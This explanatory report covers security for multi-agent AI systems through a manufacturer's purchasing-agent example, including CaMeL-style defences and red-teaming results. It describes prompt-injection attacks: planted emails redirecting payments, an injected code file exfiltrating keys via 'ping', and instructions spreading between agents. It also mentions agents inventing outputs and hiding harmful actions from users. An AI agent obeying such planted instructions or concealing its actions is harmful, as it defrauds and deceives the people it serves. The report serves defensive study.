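Agents can also do harm by passing work along without finishing it. Suppose the contract agent finds a quote unclear and returns it to the quote agent, which rewrites its summary and sends it back. If each exchange takes a minute and ten model calls, the two agents will make 4,800 calls in an eight-hour night. If each exchange also splits every open question into two, one question becomes 1,024 after ten exchanges.

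The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how a replanning loop between agents can become a security problem. In their scenario, a small flaw leads planning, retrieval and execution agents to keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks, until message traffic and tool calls strain the system. Some steps fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented outputs that later agents accept. Under these conditions, one agent picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent. The result is false information and exposed data.

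As a partial remedy, *Agent Contracts* (2026) uses "conservation laws" to keep time and resource budgets in force when an agent delegates. For example, an agent with 100 calls left could give 60 to one helper and 40 to another, but not 100 to each. A budget limits the time and resources a loop can use but does not fix the cause of the loop. It also may not stop a call that has already started, because that would need support from the model provider.

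### When a fault grows

Whether a fault dies out or grows depends largely on how many other agents each affected agent passes it to. Epidemiologists call the average the reproduction number, R:

R = number of contacts × chance of passing the fault to each

*AgentWorm* (2026) gives an example in which each affected agent has five contacts and a 40% chance of passing the fault to each, so it affects R = 5 × 0.40 = 2 more agents on average. One affected agent leads to two more, then four, eight and sixteen, making 31 in all after four steps. If a check at each hand-off stopped 60% of these transfers, the chance would fall to 16% and R to 0.8. The fault would then reach about five agents on average, including the first, because the sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … approaches 1/(1 − 0.8). Cutting the contacts from five to two instead would have the same effect on R. When R is near 1, modest changes can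 decide whether a fault stays small.

The example assumes an endless supply of unaffected agents and ignores repair. In a company with ten agents, growth must stop within a few steps, though most of the agents may have the fault by then. *AgentWorm* models a network in which each affected agent infects two others per round and operators clean up 5% of affected agents per round. In that model, the share of affected agents levels off at about 95%.

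Attacks can also spread unevenly, which an average does not show. In the experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents infected early enough to spread an attack passed it to no other agent, while the top 20% caused 62% of the spread. Checking the output of the most widely read agents could therefore prevent more harm than checking the same number of agents chosen at random.

The example's most serious omission is that agents built on the same model share weaknesses. The example treats each transfer as independent, with a 40% chance of success. If all the agents use the same model, a message might instead work on all of them or none. A message that works would spread to all five contacts, giving an R of 5, while one that doesn't would not spread at all. The average R over many messages could still be 2, but the company would face occasional large outbreaks instead of the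 steady growth the simple calculation predicts.

Having one agent check another is also less useful when they share weaknesses. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model and at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time.

Suppose the quote agent misses 10% of fraudulent quotes and the manufacturer adds a second agent with the same error rate to check its work. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1% of fraudulent quotes. With the 90% overlap, both would miss about 9.5%, so the second agent would catch almost nothing more, and multiplying the two error rates would greatly understate the risk. The agents in the experiment failed much more than 10% of the time, and the overlap may be different for rarer errors.

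Using a different model for the checker reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor brought no clear further benefit. Reid and colleagues cite a similar result from a comparison of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The agents that searched for the imaginary contact list also shared an error despite coming from different companies.

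### Why secure agents can form an insecure system

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that a system can be insecure even if every agent in it is secure when tested separately. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires two abilities, and each of two agents has a different one. The agents can reach the outcome only by working together, so testing each one alone would miss the problem.

For example, the manufacturer might decide that it is dangerous for one agent to both change bank details and pay invoices, and so let only the contract agent change the details and only the payment agent pay. A tester who examined either agent alone would correctly find that it could not send money to a new account. But if the payment agent reads bank details from the contracts, the two agents together can.

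The mathematics is simple, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The proof still matters because testing the agents separately, however carefully, cannot close the gap. Combinations of abilities are also common. Of 900 task records from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several abilities at once, although most such steps are presumably harmless.

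The arrangement of the agents matters too. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing the order in which agents contribute can change the result dramatically, and that early judgments spread whether or not they are right. It concludes that safety depends mainly on arrangement, more than on the models themselves. That conclusion is too strong, because in Vaid's experiments different models facing the same shared record cheated at rates ranging from zero to almost 100%.

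### Proofs that join the parts

Engineers have a method for reasoning about a whole system without examining every possible interaction at once. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they state what each part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. They then prove that each part keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, and that each guarantee satisfies the next part's assumption. The manufacturer's system might look like this:

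| Agent | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Quote agent | Emails come from listed suppliers | Every recorded term appears in the supplier's quote |
| Contract agent | Every recorded term appears in the supplier's quote | Contracts contain only quoted terms and checked bank details |
| Payment agent | Contracts contain only quoted terms and checked bank details | Money goes only to checked accounts, on the agreed terms |

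If all three proofs held, the company could rely on the last guarantee for as long as the first assumption was true. It could also replace one agent and recheck only that agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues list further conditions for joining two agents. For instance, the first agent may not take actions that the second agent's rules prohibit, and its output after recovering from an error must still meet the second agent's requirements. The method protects only against outcomes that someone thought to specify.

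Variable model outputs weaken the proofs. Engineers can prove how a conventional program will behave because its code determines what it does next. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* that methods for checking multi-agent systems assume well-defined rules for moving from one state to the next, which agents based on language models lack. The quote agent may read the same email 1,000 times and record a term correctly in all but the last. In the traditional method, one broken assumption voids every guarantee that depends on it.

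Ordinary software can still provide some guarantees. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) turns rules about an agent's tool calls into a small program that checks each call and always returns the same result for the same sequence of calls. Such a program could require the quote agent to save a quote before the contract agent edits a contract, but it could not easily tell whether the quote was accurate. The paper leaves rules that span several agents to future work.

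Other researchers replaced yes-or-no guarantees with probabilities in 2026. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three successive checks for a single agent: whether its plan follows instructions and policy, whether the current situation is one it may act in, and whether it carries out the plan safely. Each check has a probability of keeping its guarantee. If there are m guarantees with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the chance that all of them hold is at least:

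p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)

This minimum holds even if the failures are not independent. With three guarantees at 99%, it is 97%. With ten at 99% it is 90%, and with ten at 90% it is zero, which is of no use to the company. A more exact calculation multiplies the probability that the first guarantee holds by the probability that the second holds given the first, and so on. But someone has to measure those conditional probabilities, and do so again whenever the model changes. Bensalem and colleagues regard the extension to several agents as the most important unfinished work.

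*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) covers teams of agents that learn by trial and error. Its contracts set a minimum probability of success for each event an agent is responsible for. Two contracts can be combined only if they cover different events, which would be awkward for a company whose agents edit the same records.

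In a more empirical approach, Bhardwaj and colleagues run the parts of a system on the same tasks and record how often each part succeeds, and how often pairs and larger groups succeed together. They then calculate the lowest success rate for the whole system that is consistent with those measurements. For one four-stage system, data on single parts and pairs supported a minimum of about 25%. Adding data on groups of three raised that minimum to 41%, without any change to the system.

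The minimum of 41% is justified, but few companies would consider it high enough to let a system make payments. It also applies only to the tested models and arrangement, and it assumes that future tasks come from the same mix as the test tasks. A fraudster who writes quotes to exploit a shared weakness breaks that assumption.

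## What secure design can and cannot guarantee

Developers can protect an agent from prompt injection by making its model better at refusing planted instructions, or by building the surrounding system so that a model that follows them can do little harm. For example, the purchasing agent's developer could train the model to ignore emails asking it to change a supplier's bank details. The developer could also remove the agent's ability to change bank details, so that such an email would fail even if the model followed it.

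Developers can also help the model resist malicious instructions without retraining it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that delete suspicious instructions from a document, prompts that repeat the user's task after the document, and markings that show the model which text came from outside. All three depend on behaviour the model has learned, so none offers a firm guarantee.

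*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Google and NVIDIA, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Recent results make this conjecture less certain. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against GPT-5.5 with no added defences, and none succeeded, although 36.1% of the same attacks worked on GPT-4.1. They caution that the attacks may have been too weak, since attackers who could adapt beat every frontier model in a large public contest.

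A company can reduce expected loss by using both a better model and a secure architecture. A better model lowers the chance of compromise, while the architecture mainly lowers the chance that a harmful action is available and the size of the loss. The architecture can do this even against a new attack.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

The purchasing agent needs to edit prices and renewal dates, but not bank details. If the contract database doesn't let the agent edit bank details, the fraudster's email cannot make it change them. Permissions that distinguish only between types of action are much weaker. In 14 (78%) of the cases that *Bounded Agents* (2026) analysed, the attack used the same type of action as the legitimate task. Permission to "make payments" also covers a payment to a fraudster, so the rule has to specify which accounts the agent may pay and how much.

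Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can misuse the agent's access. A credential is a digital key that software presents to prove its identity. The finance system could issue one that works for a single invoice and expires after ten minutes, so a thief who found it in a log the next day could not use it. Expiry would not help if an attacker deceived the agent within those ten minutes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take.

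A component outside the model has to check each action before it takes effect, without relying on an earlier check. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and a single unchecked action can defeat it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not before running the network command "ping". According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and use "ping" to send them to an attacker inside a request to look up a web address.

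Isolation limits the damage when a check fails. The company could open suppliers' attachments in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer with no access to the network or the contract database, where a malicious price list could do little. Security then depends on the sandbox, the checking software and the rules working correctly, so developers should keep them small. Dehghantanha adds other components the company has to protect, including the store of keys, the index of company documents and the model's weights, because tampering with any of them would undermine the rest.

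Access limits do not control where information goes after the agent has legitimately read it. For instance, the purchasing agent needs the rival quotes but must not send them to a competitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analysed eleven real attacks, and all of them involved information flowing somewhere it should not have.

### The Rule of Two

A simple way to block such flows is to deny the agent one of the abilities an attacker needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent should have at most two in a session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

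The purchasing agent has all three, so the manufacturer would have to remove one or supervise the agent:

| Ability removed | How the agent would work | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads only terms that employees have copied from quotes | Automatic reading of emails |
| Sensitive access | It compares suppliers' public price lists | Contract renewals and payments |
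| Changes and outside messages | It drafts changes and payments for a person to release | Speed, and some of the employee's time |

The rule is easy to apply and requires no estimate of how often the model will fail. But it covers only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. Meta warns that the rule does not address the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Memory can also undermine a rule that applies to one session at a time, because a false note saved in one session may load in a later session that reads no emails.

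### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent keep all three abilities but controls how outside data can affect its actions. It builds on a 2023 design that uses two models, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A privileged model plans the work and never sees outside content, while a quarantined model reads outside content and has no tools.

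Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to pay Harlow Steel's latest invoice. The privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. Simplified, it might be:

```
email = get_latest_email("Harlow Steel")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email)
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
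```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The quarantined model reads the email and returns only an amount and an account number. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward every contract to an outside address, the instruction has no effect, because no line of the program forwards contracts. Outside data can determine which branch of the program runs, if the program has branches, but cannot add a step, a property researchers call control-flow integrity.

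A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes through it, because the fraudster can still change the account number in the email. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Values calculated from other values inherit their labels, so the account number is labelled as coming from an untrusted email.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". The manufacturer's policy might allow a payment only if the account number comes from its own supplier register. The payment to the fraudster would then fail, however convincing the email was. A reader label could also stop the agent from emailing one supplier's price to another.

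Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date. A policy can send doubtful cases to a person, but Willison warns that people asked to approve too many requests may start approving everything.

A badly written plan can also remove the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports tests in which a user asked an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool instruction the file contained. With policies switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could therefore choose the agent's actions.

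### How many tasks CaMeL completes

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, along with attacks that try to disrupt them. Several groups have run CaMeL on it. These results are for tasks without attacks:

| Tasks | Model | Protection | Completed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 97 | GPT-5.5 | None | 88.7% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
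| All 97 | GPT-4.1 | None | 75.3% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| All 97 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | CaMeL with policies | 50.5% | Nikolaou and colleagues |
| 16 banking tasks, three runs each | GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | Garby and colleagues |
| 16 banking tasks, three runs each | GPT-5.2 | CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| 16 banking tasks, three runs each | MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL without policies | 70.8% | Garby and colleagues |
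| 16 banking tasks, three runs each | MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |

The banking results are the best evidence of how the policies affect task completion, because the model and tasks stayed the same. Switching the policies on cut completion by almost half. The rows for all 97 tasks reflect both the effect of CaMeL and differences between models. Adapting CaMeL to another test set-up may also affect the results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

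Any strict policy would block some of the tasks that agents can't complete under a secure design. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the agent has to get the account number from that file, and a policy that treats files as untrusted will block the payment.

Fixed plans also fail when a task turns out to need a step that wasn't planned. For example, Harlow Steel's email might contain only a link to its billing portal. An ordinary agent would open the link, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model's plan allowed for it. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL without policies lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better models probably write plans that cover more possibilities, so this loss should continue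 to fall.

Agents that operate a screen need much more elaborate plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the privileged model plan for many things that might appear on screen. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and the system kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance. Attackers could still mislead it with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement without any change to its plan.

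A lost task matters less if a person can take it over. If the purchasing agent handles half of the renewals and passes the rest to a buyer, the company still saves about half the work. A task completed wrongly can do more harm than a refused one. In the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL and their own system both blocked 17 of the 97 tasks and allowed 22 plans that did not do what the user wanted. The completion rate counts these outcomes equally, although the manufacturer would much prefer a blocked payment to a wrong one.

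### Successors in 2026

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent and can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, after planting an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and added the email to its plan.

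Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner cannot see. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The manufacturer's quote agent could use the data channel to pass a supplier's words to the payment agent without turning them into instructions. The method currently covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, so it would not protect agents that communicate through a shared file.

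CaMeL also checks its policies against one tool call at a time. It therefore cannot easily enforce a rule such as "after changing a contract, always notify the head of purchasing", which an agent breaks by failing to act later. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, maps every path a plan could take and checks the rules against all of them before the plan runs. It sends any path that breaks a rule back to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen mostly rules that CaMeL could not enforce. Some facts, such as who can currently read a shared file, are known only during the run, so CaMeLoT leaves those checks to CaMeL.

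Garby and colleagues found faults in how CaMeL tracks labels. For example, a program might set a marker called "rich" to true and change it to false only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, that change never runs, so CaMeL does not label the marker as secret. The program can then send an email if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high.

RANDORI is an agent built on a language whose label tracking its developers proved correct. It first practises its plan in a simulated world, where mistakes have no consequences. The plan can "endorse" a specific piece of untrusted data, which lets the agent use it where a policy would normally require trusted data. The model must choose what to endorse before it reads any outside content. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking runs with its protections on, twice the share CaMeL completed with policies on. Across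 three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. These results are promising, but they cover only 16 tasks and have wide margins of error.

*SecureClaw* keeps more flexibility by letting the agent choose each step as it works. It completed 59 of the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, about twice as many as the adapted CaMeL, but a small share of attacks succeeded.

### What formal verification proves

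Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. An engineer might specify that the finance system never releases a payment of $5,000 or more without a recorded approval. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that a model's hallucinations do little harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

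Such proofs have been too expensive for most software, but Kleppmann predicts that AI will make them cheap enough to use much more widely. For example, an AI model might prove that the purchasing agent's program for opening price lists cannot crash with a memory error on any file up to 10 megabytes, as long as it opens one file at a time.

These conditions mean the proof would not cover larger files, several files opened at once or faults other than memory errors. It would still be much stronger than a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried. An agent relies on a lot of ordinary software, including its harness, its sandbox and the tools that open attachments. A memory error in any of these could let an attacker bypass the permissions, so proofs that are easy to produce could remove a serious weakness.

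These proofs don't cover how the model will respond to an email. To prove that a model never obeys a fraudulent request, someone would need an exact definition of "fraudulent", but a false invoice can have the same wording as a genuine one, and the difference may be whether the supplier delivered the goods.

A proof can establish limits on what a model's mistakes affect. Garby and colleagues treat the model as a source of unpredictable text and prove that untrusted data cannot influence a result labelled as trusted, except by stopping the program from finishing. The theorem holds even if the model is not sensible or honest, but it requires the data to be labelled correctly. Endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted, is a deliberate exception to the guarantee.

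### The purchasing agent with these protections

The developer could combine several of these designs. The privileged model would plan each renewal without seeing suppliers' emails, and the quarantined model would extract the price, quantity and delivery date from the quote. Bank details would always come from a supplier register that the agent could read but not edit. For each payment, the finance system would check the account, the order number and the total paid to that supplier that week, and hold the request if the total reached $5,000.

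This design would block the hidden request to change bank details, and the weekly total would stop the agent from splitting a $9,000 invoice to avoid approval. A policy could also block any email that contains a rival's price. However, the agent might ask Harlow Steel to beat its best rival by 5% and name a target price, and the supplier could then work out the rival's price. A stricter policy could block every message that a rival's price had influenced, but then the agent could hardly negotiate.

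A false invoice can follow every rule. A registered supplier might bill the manufacturer $4,800 for brackets it never delivered, using the right account and a valid order number. Both successful attacks on RANDORI were broadly similar. The user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's creators found the same kind of case and excluded it from the attacks their system tries to stop. The manufacturer could match invoices against delivery records, but it would then depend on those records being accurate.

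The policy may also be wrong. If an employee adds a fraudster's account to the supplier register, the finance system will allow payments to it. A weekly limit for each supplier does little against a fraudster who has registered as five suppliers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people intended, and calls verifying this an open research problem. The problem is harder for agents than for phone apps. An app does a fairly fixed job, so its developers can list the permissions in advance, but an agent's job can change with each sentence the user types.

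Some tasks need broad access. Suppose the head of purchasing asks the agent to find out why bracket costs have risen and do something about it. The agent may need every contract, years of emails and the power to renegotiate, so applying least privilege would remove little of its access. The company could split the task, giving an agent read-only access to investigate and having a person decide how to act on its findings. That would be safer, but the head of purchasing would no longer be delegating the whole task.

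*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Paying invoices is routine, so an agent doing it loses little from this restriction and gains valuable protection. For open-ended research, the restriction may remove most of the reason for using an agent, and it is often better to give the agent no confidential data instead.

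### What the architecture takes as given

There is a strong case that architecture does more for security than policy documents do. A manufacturer could state in its rulebook and in the agent's instructions that the agent must never pay an unregistered account. A persuasive email might still lead the model to break this rule, and a busy employee might not notice. A check in the finance system applies to every request, and an auditor can test it by submitting a forbidden payment.

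The test results support this view. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack required an action that the user's task would never include. Fixing the plan in advance generally defeats such attacks before any data policy is needed. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists for *AI Security Priorities*. The group ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security measures and formal verification ninth.

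A finance system would enforce a limit of $50,000 as reliably as one of $5,000. People have to decide what the limit should be, which suppliers belong in the register, whether a quote is confidential and when an agent may use untrusted data before the software can enforce those decisions. Changing one of them can affect the risk more than a better sandbox would.

A company that lets an agent make payments also has to decide how much loss to accept. Suppose the agent makes 400 payments under $5,000 each month, and an employee who costs $40 an hour would need five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would cost about $1,333 a month. If the expected loss from fraud is $245 a month, the checks would cost more than they could save on average. If the expected loss is $1,960, the checks are worthwhile only if they prevent more than about 68% of it. A company that could not survive one bad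 month might pay for the checks in either case. Engineers can build the system with or without the checks, but someone with authority over the company's money has to make the decision.

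## What testing before deployment can and cannot show

To decide how much loss to accept, a company needs some idea of how often its agent will fail. Before the agent goes live, testing is the best way to find out. Testers can give the agent ordinary work and count its mistakes, or they can attack it themselves (red teaming). One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a test in which every attack fails proves much less, because the testers may have missed an attack that works.

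### How testers build a test

Testers start with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the purchasing agent, the developer might assume a fraudster who can email the agent and knows which tools it uses, but can't log in to the company's systems. The testers then build copies of the mailbox, contract database and finance system, so that no real money moves. They give the agent a benign task, such as renewing the bracket contract, but one of the quotes it receives contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account. They check separately whether the agent renewed the contract correctly and whether it made the payment, because it may have done both.

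An agent that did nothing would never obey an attacker, so a low attack success rate means little without a measure of usefulness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, compared eleven models. Nemotron 3 Ultra obeyed 1.2% of the planted instructions, compared with 3.1% for Reflection's own model, Beam. But some of Nemotron's apparent security came from failing to act at all. It completed only 60.8% of its ordinary tasks when nobody attacked it, while Beam completed 87.6%.

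The scores also depend on who or what decides whether an attack worked. A program can easily check whether a payment went out, but judging whether an email gave away a hint of a rival's price is harder to automate with fixed rules, so testers often use another AI model to decide. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark released in October, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful and a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

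The definition of success can matter even more. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gray Swan contest, in which most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because only roughly half of these also met the other criteria. The higher figure is more relevant for the purchasing agent, because a manufacturer loses the money whether or not the agent mentions the payment.

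AgentDojo, the benchmark that several groups used to test CaMeL, dates from 2024 and follows the same basic design. Its original attacks are fixed texts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such texts no longer worked on the newest models by mid-2025. Developers still use modified versions of AgentDojo. Reflection runs MirrorDojo, alongside MirrorDyn, which it adapted from the 2026 benchmark AgentDyn. Other tests in use in 2026 include the attacks from Gray Swan's contests, *INFUSE*, and 100 scenarios that Kurakin and colleagues built at Google DeepMind.

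### Three studies with stronger attackers

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is an early demonstration of how much a test result depends on the attacker. It describes tests on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. ("Hijacking" means prompt injection that leads an agent to do something harmful.) CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, developed new attacks using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks. CAISI then tried them on office tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack environments, which CAISI had not used to develop them.

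CAISI also attempted each of five malicious tasks 25 times. With repeated attempts, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, a large increase, though smaller than it would have been if the attempts were independent. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, so the average combined minor outcomes with severe ones. The manufacturer would learn more from the success rate for redirecting payments alone.

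*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute with many more models and attackers. The contest lasted a month in the spring of 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and participants succeeded against every model. Attacks through planted content succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks through direct chat.

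The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attempt caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. Because the organisers kept only attacks that had already worked, these rates overstate how often a newly written attack would work. They are still good evidence that attackers can reuse each other's discoveries.

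The third study tested defences instead of bare models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, against 12 published defences. Most of these had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gave their automated attackers large computing budgets and let them revise each attempt based on the result of the last. They also held a contest for human attackers with more than 500 participants. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

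One of the twelve defenses marks outside text, and another repeats the user's task after the document. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The most resistant of the separate detectors let 71% of attacks through. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

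Some of the twelve defences protect against users who misuse a chatbot, which is not the purchasing agent's main problem, and the models behind them are now old. The finding about testing has held up better than the specific numbers. It also has a precedent in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences against inputs designed to mislead machine-learning models, even though their builders had tried to test them adaptively. Builders tend to stop attacking their own work too early, which is a good reason to have someone else do it.

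### The newest results

Kurakin and colleagues published the closest equivalent for current models in November 2026. Their attacker consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and can make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The strongest version, running on Gemini 4 Argon, broke 34 of 100 scenarios when the target was also Gemini 4 Argon. It broke 99 against three leading models whose weights anyone can download.

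Reflection had tested the same three models with a single fixed attack, which almost never worked:

| Model or defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% | CAISI |
| Marking outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Extra training (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 99% | *Beam Model Technical Report*; Kurakin and colleagues |
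| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 99% | *Beam Model Technical Report*; Kurakin and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% | *Beam Model Technical Report*; Kurakin and colleagues |

In the last three rows, the two tests used different scenarios, and the adaptive figure is the share of scenarios that the swarm broke at least once in its 320 attempts. These differences explain part of the gap. Even so, a deployer who had seen only the fixed-attack results would have badly misjudged these models.

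There are two reasons not to read the 34% for Gemini 4 Argon as the chance that it would hand money to a fraudster. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places around the model. They also gave the swarm harmless goals, such as getting the agent to record someone's blood pressure when it was supposed to be booking a tutor. A model might accept an odd but innocent request and still refuse to pay a stranger. The researchers chose such goals to measure whether a model follows planted instructions at all, and they point out that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. A request that the purchasing agent change one field in a contract might look just as innocent.

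A swarm running on the weaker GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, an older and much less resistant model than Argon. With Google's defences switched on, the swarm broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts per scenario. An adaptive attacker published by other researchers broke only two.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the developer runs N independent trials and the agent fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^N. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

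(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call p a 95% upper bound because any higher failure rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

After 3,000 clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, there would be 500 failures in 500,000 actions. If the purchasing agent makes 400 small payments a month, about five a year would be wrong. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. A developer who wanted a bound of one in a million would need three million clean trials. A single failure in N trials raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N.

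*Beam Model Technical Report* warns that observing no failures does not mean the failure rate is zero. With 949 runs per model, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.3%. Even this is too optimistic, because the runs were not independent. They reused 97 ordinary tasks and the same attack message, with different goals filled in. If a model's response depended mainly on the wording of that message, the 949 runs would amount to little more than a single trial.

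A more basic problem is that the bound describes an average. Let q(x) be how often the testers choose an input x, and f(x) the chance that the agent fails on it. The test then estimates:

average failure rate = sum of q(x) × f(x) over all inputs

This average is what the company needs to know if real inputs arrive in the same proportions as the test inputs. Ordinary work may roughly match those proportions, but a fraudster will pick the inputs with the highest f(x).

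For example, suppose one wording in 10,000 always makes the purchasing agent redirect a payment. If the developer tries 3,000 wordings at random, there is a 74% chance that none of them triggers the failure. The developer can then correctly report an upper bound of 0.1% on the average failure rate, which is actually 0.01%. But a fraudster who finds the wording can make the agent redirect a payment every time they send it.

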